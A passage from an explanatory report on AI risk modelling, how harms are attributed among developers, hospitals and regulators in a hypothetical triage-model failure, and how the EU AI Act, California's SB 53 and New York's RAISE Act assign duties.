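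A small network for phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, might have three nodes: whether an AI model writes expert-level messages, whether it passes a test of persuasive writing, and whether an attack succeeds. Suppose analysts start with a 40% chance that the model writes at an expert level. An expert-level model passes the test 90% of the time, and a weaker one passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives:

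P(expert-level | passes) = (0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75

If expert-level messages succeed 6% of the time and weaker ones 2%, the test result raises an attack's chance of success from 3.6% to 5%. A company that had promised to add safeguards at 4.5% would now have to add them. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a test result could trigger a decision without anyone having to argue about the word "meaningful".

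The network can combine judgement with data in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's confidence as a number of past observations. The Beta distribution with α = 6 and β = 14 counts as 20 imaginary attempts with six successes. If investigators later observe 20 real attempts with 12 successes, the new average is 18 out of 40, or 45%. A more confident expert's estimate would change less.

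Dependence between steps is easier to include in a network than in a list of independent steps. An attacker's skill can be one node with arrows to every stage of the attack, so evidence of skill at one stage also raises the estimates for the others. Defences can have nodes too.

But the tables grow quickly. A node with five influences, each with three possible values, needs probabilities for 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and experts would have seen few of them. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so the gradual decline of the triage model through monthly retraining is as hard to represent here as it was in a fault tree. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks for a few important thresholds. They illustrate their approach with phishing, but don't propose a definitive threshold.

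### What 22 experts left unresolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The field still has no agreed way to diagram a risk. Fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams are all candidates, and two teams that model the same attack with different methods may struggle to compare their results.

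Dependence between parameters also has no good solution. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, or 10 for five parameters and 45 for ten. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent. This is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. But estimating 45 correlations from almost no data could add more uncertainty than it removes. This is a strong argument for simple models, and participants doubted that the available evidence justified much more detail.

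Coverage is incomplete even for cyberattacks, where analysts have long lists of techniques to work from. A model that includes only some of the ways to cause harm will tend to underestimate the total risk, so participants suggested that many current results are effectively lower bounds. That reading is reasonable, but a result could still exceed the true risk if the experts greatly overestimate the risk from the scenarios they include.

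The hardest problem is checking whether a model is right. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. AI researchers have no past catastrophes to compare their models with, and they build the models to help prevent such catastrophes. They can still test some parts of a model. In an uplift study, for example, novices attempt a hacking task with or without an AI system, and researchers could compare the difference in results with the experts' estimate. Analysts can also vary each input to see how much the model's output changes. This shows which inputs deserve more research, but not whether their values are correct.

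Some forecasts can be tested sooner. One of the cyber models predicts that ransomware groups will carry out substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which they lock and steal a victim's data, once AI can reliably solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. But AI capabilities and attackers' habits are changing at the same time, so it would be hard to prove that AI caused the increase. If no increase appeared, though, that would be useful evidence against the model.

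Using AI systems to simulate experts makes validation even harder. Simulated experts are cheap and always available, but Jackson and colleagues worry about using AI systems to judge the danger of similar systems, because the judges may share those systems' weaknesses.

Given these problems, the emerging view at the workshop was that the field needs several models instead of one. Weather forecasters already combine predictions from different models and give more weight to the models with better records. AI risk models have no record yet, but analysts can still look for conclusions that hold under different assumptions. They should be cautious about agreement between models that use the same benchmarks and experts, because one mistake could affect them all.

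### What unreliable numbers can support

Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of the total damage and still rank the possible precautions in the same order. In the hospital tree, for example, if the true chance that the developer releases a serious flaw is 1% instead of 10%, the probability of disaster falls from 0.0074 to 0.00074. Collecting reports would still remove 73% of the risk, and creating an authority to withdraw the model would still remove 19%, because neither share depends on how often the developer releases a serious flaw. A regulator who could make only one of these reforms would therefore choose the same one with either figure.

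But suppose the regulator would approve the triage model only if the chance of disaster was no more than 1 in 1,000. The model would fail with the first figure and pass with the second, so the decision would depend entirely on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

Rankings can be wrong too. If the reports were missing in only 10% of countries and the authority to act were missing in 30%, the second reform would become the better one. A ranking is most trustworthy when it stays the same under every estimate that experts find plausible, and analysts can check this without knowing which estimate is right.

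Certifying safety requires much stronger evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft makers can support such a claim with tests of known components and long operating records. AI developers have neither for a catastrophe. They would also need an upper limit on the risk, while current risk models are closer to giving a lower limit.

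A credible lower bound on the total risk is still enough to justify a regulator's refusal. If a few well-supported scenarios together exceed the regulator's limit, adding the missing ones can't bring the total below it. But if their total is below the limit, that doesn't show the system is safe, because the missing scenarios might be the most dangerous.

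## Do the taxonomies hold developers or deployers accountable?

Many taxonomies of AI risk don't connect harms to organisations, so they don't help a regulator decide who must act. If a triage model is too dangerous, for example, the regulator could order the developer to repair it or order the hospitals to stop using it. These taxonomies also don't help a public inquiry choose whom to question if patients have already died.

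### Four questions about one disaster

"Who is accountable?" can mean four things. It can mean who caused the harm, through something they did or failed to do. It can mean who could have prevented it, which requires both the power to act and enough information to know that action is needed. It can mean who had a duty to prevent it under a law, a contract or a professional standard. Or it can mean who must explain it to people who can impose consequences.

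| Question | Developer | Hospitals | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused the deaths? | It trained the model on too few elderly patients | They told staff to follow the scores | It contributed only by failing to act |
| Who could have prevented them? | It could have tested the model on elderly patients | They could have tested it on their own records | It could have withdrawn the model, if the reports had revealed the pattern |
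| Who had a duty to prevent them? | It had duties under safety law and its contracts | They had a duty of care to patients | It had duties under the law that created it |
| Who must answer for them? | It answers to courts, customers and the regulator | They answer to patients, families and courts | It answers to the legislature |

The person who has to answer for a harm may not be the one who caused it. Suppose the triage company appoints a new chief executive after the deaths. She neither caused them nor could have prevented them, but the inquiry will still call her to explain what the company did. A contractor who followed faulty instructions and mislabelled some of the training records helped to cause the deaths, but may never have to answer to anyone. Answering for a harm also doesn't imply fault, since an organisation can explain its conduct and satisfy an inquiry that it acted properly.

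Critch and Russell say they base their taxonomy on accountability, which they spell out as "whose actions led to the risk, were they unified, and were they deliberate?" These questions cover causes and intentions, but not who had a duty to prevent the harm or who must answer for it, which is what a regulator or court would usually mean by accountability.

### Many hands

Even identifying who caused a harm is difficult when many people contributed to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. It is hard to identify any one official as responsible for the result of a government's decisions because so many officials contribute to them.

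Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied the idea to software. One of its cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software had faults, the designers had removed hardware safeguards that earlier machines had, and operators had grown used to ignoring error messages.

The Therac-25 had one manufacturer, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes AI supply chains as networks of outsourced models, data and tools from many contributors. In *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, BSA, a trade association for software companies, gives a simple example in which one company develops a model, a second builds it into an application and a third uses the application in its business.

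The hospital case would have such a chain if the triage company built its product on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. MIT's *AI Developer (General-Purpose AI)* lists these three as general-purpose developers. The triage company is a specialised developer, like the radiology firm Aidoc in MIT's *AI Developer (Specialized AI)*.

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) points out that companies in such a chain often can't see far along it, and calls the limit of their view the "accountability horizon". Suppose the general-purpose developer updates its model and the triage scores shift slightly. The hospitals notice the shift but deal only with the triage company. The triage company may not know that the underlying model has changed, and the general-purpose developer may not know that any hospital depends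 on it. All three contributed to the problem, but none has enough information to prevent the harm.

This is a worse version of the problem Thompson described. Officials in one government usually have a common superior who can demand their files, while companies in a supply chain often have only contracts with the companies they deal with directly. Industry groups have begun to propose divisions of responsibility. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, which its board approved in May 2026, is meant to identify who is accountable among the companies that build and run AI systems. Agreeing in advance on who does what is useful, but the companies that write such frameworks have an interest in where the responsibility falls.

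### Who is the "creator"?

Critch and Russell avoid part of this difficulty because the questions in their taxonomy are only about an AI technology's creators. But their descriptions of the leaves also cover the technology's users, so the questions and the leaves don't always match.

The first question in TASRA's decision tree is whether one unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. A "no" leads to the category "diffusion of responsibility", which TASRA describes as covering technology where nobody is uniquely accountable for its "creation or use". If one company makes a product and thousands of others use it harmfully, the answer is "yes", but the case still fits the description of diffusion of responsibility.

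Critch and Russell place their story "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", about an algorithm that predicts arrests, at the leaf for diffuse responsibility. But if the scientists who released the algorithm worked as one team, an analyst following the taxonomy should never reach that leaf. Critch and Russell presumably chose it because the harm comes from so many separate users, which is a sensible judgement about the deployers rather than the developers.

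The leaves for weapons have a similar mismatch. The last question is whether the creators mainly act for a state, but the leaf it leads to describes AI that states deploy in war, civil war or law enforcement. An army that buys targeting software from a company deploys it without creating it. The leaf for criminals describes people who create harmful AI, but Critch and Russell's examples are ordinary products that criminals repurpose. Their proposed remedy, scrambling a program so that hackers can't remove its safety check, makes sense only if the developer and the criminal are different people.

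How a harm is classified can depend on who counts as the creator. Suppose a company sells call centres a model that can speak in any voice. A gang subscribes, uses the model to impersonate bank staff, and empties accounts across the country.

| Who counts as the creator | What they expected | Leaf | Critch and Russell's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | A large effect but no substantial risk | Worse than expected | Research on making AI serve people's interests |
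| The company | Widespread fraud, which it tolerated | Willful indifference | Laws, industry norms and audits |
| The gang | To rob people across the country | Criminal weaponization | Software that is hard to modify |
| The gang | To rob only a few people | Bigger than expected | Professional standards and limits on impact |
| Both, with no common plan | Different things | Diffusion of responsibility | Oversight of the whole system |

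The victims lose the same money in every row, but the remedies have little in common. One remedy, professional standards, is useless here because a gang won't follow them.

Critch and Russell also don't say when a user becomes a creator. A gang that only types scripts into the company's website has created very little, but one that retrains the model on recordings of real bank staff and connects it to an automatic dialler has arguably built a new system.

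An analyst could deal with this by going through the questions twice, once for the developer and once for the deployer. The voice fraud might then count as willful indifference by the company and criminal weaponization by the gang, and both remedies would apply. The triage disaster would be "worse than expected" for the developer and diffusion of responsibility for the hospitals, because hundreds of them decided separately to adopt the model. Each pass would still be exhaustive, but a disaster would no longer have a single label, and a supply chain of four companies would need four passes.

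### Human or AI, before or after deployment

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks by whether the cause is human or AI, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. This classification doesn't use the word "creator", but it doesn't identify an organisation either.

"Human" could mean the engineer who trained the triage model, the manager who told nurses to follow it or a hacker who altered it. "AI" is even less helpful to an inquiry, which can't question a triage model under oath or make it pay compensation. Timing seems more useful, because developers do much of their work before deployment, but it doesn't reliably separate developers from deployers. A developer may keep updating its model for years after deployment, and a hospital runs its own tests after the developer releases the model but before using it with patients.

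Suppose a hospital keeps ordering staff to follow an AI system's scores after nurses have reported missed cases, and the regulator doesn't read the reports. An analyst would probably record both failures the same way, as human, unintentional and after deployment, although the hospital and the regulator have different duties. The categories don't separate them because the compilers wanted to sort published descriptions of risk, which needn't name an organisation. Anyone using the categories to assign responsibility would have to add the organisation's name, and reviewers might disagree about which one to name more than about anything else in the record.

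### Giving each basic event an owner

A fault tree is easier to adapt because its basic events are specific. An analyst can label each one with the organisation that should prevent it. In the hospital tree, the developer is responsible for the release of a serious flaw, the hospitals for the checks that miss it, and the regulator for the two failures of oversight. Every minimal cut set then contains a failure by each of the three.

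Naming an owner for each event takes judgement. A regulator can decide to collect reports, but it can't give itself the legal authority to withdraw a model, so the owner of that missing authority may be the legislature. If the hospitals rely on the developer's test results instead of running their own tests, the owner could be either party, because the hospitals chose to rely on results that the developer supplied. "Nobody collects reports" may also mean that no organisation has ever had the task, in which case naming an owner is a proposal about who should have it.

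Because the disaster requires all three organisations to fail, each can truthfully tell an inquiry that the others could have prevented the deaths. This is no defence, since each failure was necessary. The tree's calculations also can't be read as shares of blame, because they add up to 300%. Preventing the developer's failure would remove 100% of the risk, as would preventing the hospitals' failure or preventing both failures of oversight.

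The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result, would make the organisations' shares add up to 100%. To apply it, the analyst imagines the organisations becoming perfect one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the reduction in risk that each one brings. Whichever goes first removes all the risk, and each goes first in a third of the orders, so each receives a one-third share. This split is a poor guide to blame because it ignores how careful each organisation was. It would be the same whether the hospitals missed 20% of serious flaws or 90%.

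Importance measures are even more misleading if people take them for blame. The Birnbaum importance of the developer's error is the chance that the other safeguards fail, which is 0.20 × 0.37 = 0.074 with the invented probabilities from the hospital tree. If the hospitals become careless and miss 90% of flaws, it rises to 0.90 × 0.37 = 0.333. The importance of the hospitals' own failure stays at 0.10 × 0.37 = 0.037, because the calculation doesn't include their own failure rate. The developer's error now looks 4.5 times as important, although only the hospitals' behavior has changed. Birnbaum importance is useful for deciding where an improvement would help most, but it doesn't measure who has behaved badly.

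A fault tree can help judge fault if somebody supplies a standard of care from outside the tree, for example from industry practice or a court. Suppose a reasonably careful developer would release a serious flaw 2% of the time, not 10%, and the hospitals and the regulator are performing as well as anyone could expect. The probability of disaster with a careful developer would be 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.37 = 0.00148 instead of 0.0074. The developer's substandard work therefore accounts for 80% of the risk, and the remaining 20% would exist even if everyone met the standard. If the hospitals also fell short, their share of the risk would again overlap with the developer's.

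### Duties need authority and information

STPA deals with duties more directly, because the analyst turns each safety constraint into responsibilities for particular controllers. For example, if the constraint is that patients with sepsis must not wait too long, the analyst might make the developer responsible for comparing each new version with the first. The hospitals would report patients' ages and scores along with deaths, and the regulator would combine the reports and order a withdrawal if necessary.

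The diagram of controllers also lets the analyst check whether each controller can carry out its responsibilities. A controller needs an action it can take and feedback that indicates when to take it. A hospital might make its nurses responsible for catching the model's mistakes but forbid them to overrule its scores, so they could not correct the mistakes they found. The regulator in the earlier example can withdraw the model, but the reports it receives omit the information it needs to decide when to do so. In both cases, blaming the nurses or the regulator would not make future patients safer.

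An AI system can be a controller in such a diagram, for example if it moves patients up the queue by itself. But it can't answer to an inquiry, so the analyst still needs to identify a person or organisation above it who will.

STPA is the most useful of these methods for assigning duties before anything goes wrong, but the analyst's diagram isn't binding. A regulator may lack the legal power to carry out the duties it is assigned, and a developer may refuse to carry out its own. Someone with authority over these organisations has to turn the proposed duties into rules and enforce them.

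### Whom 272 experts hold responsible

The methods discussed so far leave the analyst to assign responsibility. Saeri and colleagues instead asked the experts in their Delphi study to assign it for all 24 risks in the Repository. Peter Slattery, one of the core researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the purpose was to work out "who needs to do what differently".

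In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives the study's definition of responsibility, which has three parts:

- **Obligation:** how far the actor should lead or initiate efforts to address the risk.
- **Capability:** how far it has the specialised skills and resources to do so.
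- **Causal influence:** how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

These parts correspond to having a duty, being able to prevent the harm and causing it. None of them covers who must answer for the harm afterwards. The experts also gave a single rating for all three parts, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A rating of 4 for a regulator might reflect a strong obligation and little capability, while the same rating for a developer might reflect the reverse.

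The results for five of the actors were:

| Actor | Rating for responsibility |
|---|---|
| General-purpose developers | Median of 4 to 5 on nearly all risks |
| Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) | Median of 4 to 5 on most risks |
| Deployers | Moderate to high on many risks |
| Users | At most moderate, according to the paper's results |
| Affected stakeholders | Median of 2 to 3 on most risks |

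Saeri and colleagues aren't consistent about users, whom they describe in their discussion as having moderate to high responsibility across many risks.

The experts therefore put more responsibility on those who build general-purpose models than on those who use them. One compared AI to social media, where individuals choose to share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene. Another thought governance actors had even more responsibility than companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them.

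Saeri and colleagues argue for starting with the developer because the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in the model can reduce several risks at once. They also argue that, for the most severe harms, action by deployers or users would come too late or be too small in scale. This is convincing for a model that can help design a weapon, because the attacker may be the one deploying it, but less so for the triage disaster. A hospital can test the model on its own patients before relying on it, and it knows more about them than the developer does. The triage company is also a specialised developer, so the finding about general-purpose developers doesn't directly apply to it.

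The experts also had to give all deployers a single rating, even though some can do more than others. A company that builds a model into its own product can alter that product, while a hospital may only be able to stop using the model.

### Risks that don't fit the pattern

The company that built a model is in a poor position to reduce risks such as inequality, unemployment and the concentration of power, which depend on markets and on who owns the technology. Saeri and colleagues write that safeguards in a model can't resolve these problems, which call for measures such as competition policy and labour protections. A general-purpose developer may contribute a great deal to these risks but lack the authority to fix them, and a single rating can't show both.

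Experts disagree for a different reason about infrastructure providers, which supply computing power and data. Whether these providers are responsible for harm from several interacting AI systems depends on how much weight people give to distant causes compared with immediate ones. The category also combines data suppliers with cloud companies, although of these, only a data supplier could have noticed that the triage records contained too few elderly patients.

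Experts' answers about the welfare of AI systems were the least usable. Some rated responsibility for harm to AI systems and others rated responsibility for harm to humans, so Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main figures.

### The people at risk and the people in charge

The experts also rated each actor's vulnerability, meaning how exposed it is to a risk and how badly the harm would affect it. MIT's *Vulnerability* stresses that these ratings show who is likely to suffer, not who should act. Users and affected stakeholders received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. Developers typically received 3 to 4, and infrastructure providers received 2 on most risks.

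The actors with the most responsibility therefore have less to lose than some others. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, the economic term for taking too little care because someone else would suffer the consequences. A developer that delays a release for testing pays for the delay, while the public gets most of the benefit.

Such a gap is normal in other industries. Passengers are the most vulnerable to a plane crash, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give manufacturers a reason to protect passengers. Saeri and colleagues consider such arrangements new or missing for AI. Developers' vulnerability ratings already reflect some of this pressure, because they include exposure to lawsuits, reputational damage and regulation. Stronger liability would raise developers' vulnerability and narrow the gap, but it might not make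 the public less exposed at first.

When several actors share responsibility, each can add a safeguard that may catch what the others miss. But each may also assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem, which Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink".

They also warn that the two actors with the highest ratings could weaken together. Competition discourages developers from taking precautions and tempts them to lobby for weaker rules. This is a common cause in the sense of fault tree analysis. Suppose competition is equally likely to be mild or intense. When it is mild, the developer releases a serious flaw 4% of the time and oversight fails 20% of the time. When it is intense, the figures are 16% and 54%. The averages are the same 10% and 37% as in the hospital tree, but the chance of disaster is 0.0094 instead of 0.0074, because both safeguards tend to fail in the same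 conditions. (The figures are again invented.)

### How much weight the ratings can bear

The ratings are opinions, and the experts who gave them were not a representative sample of those involved. Only nine reported working for a frontier AI company and 12 for a government, so most were assigning the highest responsibility to organisations other than their own. Among those who gave a region, 79% came from Europe or North America. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the analysis.

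Saeri and colleagues report that experts agreed most at the extremes, for example on who had primary responsibility. This may be partly due to how the researchers defined consensus. At least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median, and most experts had to choose the median itself (the paper sets this second threshold at 60% in one place and 50% in another). If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, so the second condition is already met or nearly met. If the median is 3, fewer than half may have chosen it. Consensus around a median of 4 can also include both people who think an actor is only moderately responsible and people who think it is primarily responsible.

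The results are easy to misread because of how they are presented to the public. MIT's *Responsibility* introduces them as answers to who "should bear responsibility", which sounds like a question about duty alone. A regulator could cite a rating of 5 for developers as evidence that experts believe a particular developer has failed in its duty. But the experts were rating developers as a category, not the conduct of any one company, and they may have chosen 5 because developers have the best engineers.

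More evidence could improve some parts of the ratings, such as which actors have the skills to reduce a risk, but it would not settle all the disagreements. Saeri and colleagues describe the dispute over responsibility as largely normative, meaning it concerns what ought to happen. Two experts could agree on every fact about the triage disaster and still disagree about whether the developer or the hospitals should compensate the families.

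## How does the law divide duties between developers and deployers?

The European Union's AI Act sets different duties for organisations that supply AI systems and those that use them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their duties on the developers of the most advanced models, not on the businesses that use those models.

### Who owes what in the European Union

The AI Act calls developers "providers". According to *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an annotated copy of the law, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges money. The definition of a deployer that the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes covers anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes.

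In the hospital case, the triage company is the provider and each hospital is a deployer. The company would still be the provider if it had paid a contractor to build the entire product and sold it under its own brand. The provider's duties therefore go to whoever's name is on the product, which is much easier to establish than who caused a flaw.

The Act's strictest rules for systems already in use apply to "high-risk" ones, and its list of these includes emergency triage. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Deployers have a shorter list of duties, which AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out. The main ones would affect the hospitals as follows:

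| Deployer's duty | In the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Staff use the scores only for the patients and purposes the company specifies |
| Give oversight to people with competence, training and authority | Nurses can overrule a score |
| Use relevant, representative input data, where the deployer controls it | Staff enter complete and accurate symptoms |
| Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary | A hospital that suspects the scores are dangerous stops using them and tells the company and the authorities |
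| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Investigators can see which scores patients received |
| Inform people when the system helps to make decisions about them | Patients know that a model has scored them |

The second duty would make it harder for a hospital to forbid its nurses to overrule the scores.

Article 26 doesn't require hospitals to test the model on their own patients' records before adopting it, although the fault tree includes those checks as a safeguard. Hospitals may still owe patients such a check under other laws.

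The reporting duty also depends on somebody noticing a problem. A hospital that sees one extra death every ten weeks may never have reason to suspect the model. If it does identify a serious incident, it must tell the provider, here the triage company, and then the authorities. The company should therefore receive reports from many hospitals and could combine them. Hospitals must keep logs for at least six months, but the triage disaster takes two years to become visible. By then, a hospital that kept only the minimum would have deleted three-quarters of the logs from that period.

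### How a deployer becomes a provider

A hospital can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, gives three ways for this to happen with a high-risk system:

- **Rebranding.** The hospital puts its own name on a system that is already on the market, for example to sell it to smaller hospitals. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
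- **Substantial modification.** The hospital changes the system significantly, perhaps by retraining it on local records, and it remains high-risk.
- **A new purpose.** The hospital takes a system that wasn't high-risk, such as a general chatbot, and uses it to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. If the triage company knew that its model was trained on data from few elderly patients, it would have to tell a hospital that was retraining the model.

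The original provider has no duty to help under this rule if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. For example, the maker of a general chatbot can write "not for medical triage" in its terms, and then doesn't have to help a hospital that uses it for triage anyway. Without this exception, the maker might have to support thousands of uses it never intended. But a hospital that ignores the terms still takes on a provider's duties, and it might lack the information it needs to carry them out.

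Article 25 also covers suppliers further back in the chain. A company that supplies a model for somebody else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give. Such an agreement could let the triage company see past the "accountability horizon" that Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe, for example by requiring the supplier of an underlying model to announce updates. The rule exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. It is less clear how the rule would work if the supplier had already prohibited the use in question.

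### The 2026 delay

These duties in Articles 25 and 26 do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking products were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A triage product could belong to both groups.

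The Omnibus also made breaches of the duties to cooperate punishable by fines.

The rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppose two private hospital groups use the same flawed triage model, which went on sale in 2026, and in 2028 the developer redesigns only one group's version to fix the flaw. The repaired version would have to meet the new requirements, but the flawed one might not. Such transitional rules spare companies from rebuilding every old product at once, but here they would give the developer a reason not to fix the flaw.

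### Models with systemic risk

The triage company might have built its product on another firm's general-purpose model. The most capable of these models have duties of their own, which have applied since 2 August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four for the provider:

1. Evaluate the model, including with tests that try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use.
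3. Record and report serious incidents.
4. Protect the model and the equipment it runs on from cyberattack.

A systemic risk under the Act is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition has no minimum number of deaths, which makes it more flexible than SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but harder to apply.

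The flaw in the triage model probably isn't a systemic risk in this sense, even though it kills thousands of people. It comes from a shortage of elderly patients in the training records and could occur in a much less capable model. The rules for high-risk systems would have to cover it instead.

Few companies have these extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on these duties assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have them. In a statement accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the European Commission to update it.

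A business that adapts one of these models becomes its provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes the test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a numerical guide, under which a modification creates a new model if it uses a third of the original's training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations.

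The computation used to train a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the original computation. The criminals who retrained a voice model in the previous section's example would therefore have used far less computation than the numerical threshold, even if they had made the model much more harmful.

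The law also divides supervision. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, systems built on them by the same corporate group that made the model. National authorities supervise most other systems and deployers. If the triage company used another firm's model, one authority could have the information about the model while others had the reports from hospitals. The regulator in the STPA diagram would then be at least two organisations, which would need to share this information.

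### California and New York

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that the framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally. Such models could cause harm before any customer has access to them.

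A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For the biggest companies the share is much smaller, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will also apply to large developers. It will require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

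Neither state's law would have given the hospitals any duties. That is understandable for the harms SB 53 covers, such as an AI-assisted chemical attack, because an attacker willing to kill 50 people would ignore a requirement to file a safety framework.

### Does any of these laws require a top-down analysis?

The most detailed instructions are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it have to show some other adequate way of complying with the Act. A company that signs it agrees to:

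1. List the systemic risks that could come from its model, starting from types of risk in an appendix and adding information about similar models and past incidents.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of these risks to decide which ones are systemic.
3. Include four risks regardless: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
4. Write scenarios for each risk.
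5. Model each risk, using the scenarios and "at least state-of-the-art" methods.
6. Estimate its probability and severity.
7. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and go ahead only if they are.

This process is loosely top-down, because it moves from kinds of harm to particular scenarios, but it doesn't require a fault tree, STPA or a Bayesian network. The estimate in step 6 can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". One company could submit a tree with a probability on every branch and a competitor could submit a few paragraphs and a label, and both could say they had modelled the risk.

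Jackson and colleagues observe that the Code doesn't define "state of the art" and that SB 53 also leaves the details of the assessment largely open. This flexibility is reasonable because researchers still disagree about how to model AI risk. A law that prescribed fault trees in 2025 might have forced companies to omit every feedback loop from their analysis for years. But a regulator can't easily show that a company's method is inadequate if nobody has agreed what an adequate one looks like.

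The Code's rules for accepting risk also weaken the incentive to model it well. Companies must normally define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may, but need not, add estimates of risk. A company could therefore carry out steps 4 to 6 conscientiously and still base its decision mostly on capability tests, which, as Touzet and colleagues object, measure only one input to the risk. The Code does require the decision to take the analysis into account, but how much the analysis affects the decision will depend largely on how strictly the AI Office reads that requirement.

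The results aren't encouraging when companies can choose their own methods. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with a range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified yet. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

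These scores measure what companies promised in writing, not what they did, and a company may have good practices it hasn't published. Researchers at SaferAI, which did the scoring, also proposed the criteria, so a company with a different but sensible approach could lose points. But a company that combined the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that the low scores aren't simply the result of an impossible standard.

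The vagueness matters more once a law punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that helps novices with more than 10% of the steps in making a pathogen, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". Only the first promise is specific enough for a court to easily find that it was broken. Such a law therefore gives developers a reason to remove the numbers from their frameworks, unless regulators also set minimum standards for what the frameworks contain.

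### Which types of harm the duties fit

All these laws can work only if there is someone they can bind. They work best for the three middle types in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, in which one group creates a technology without meaning to hurt anyone. The laws require a developer that underestimates its product's effects to test it, and one that carries on despite knowing about the danger to explain why it considers the risk acceptable.

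Deliberate harm is more difficult to regulate, because the law has to rely on developers to make misuse harder. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that states use exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover most of the sixth type, state weaponization.

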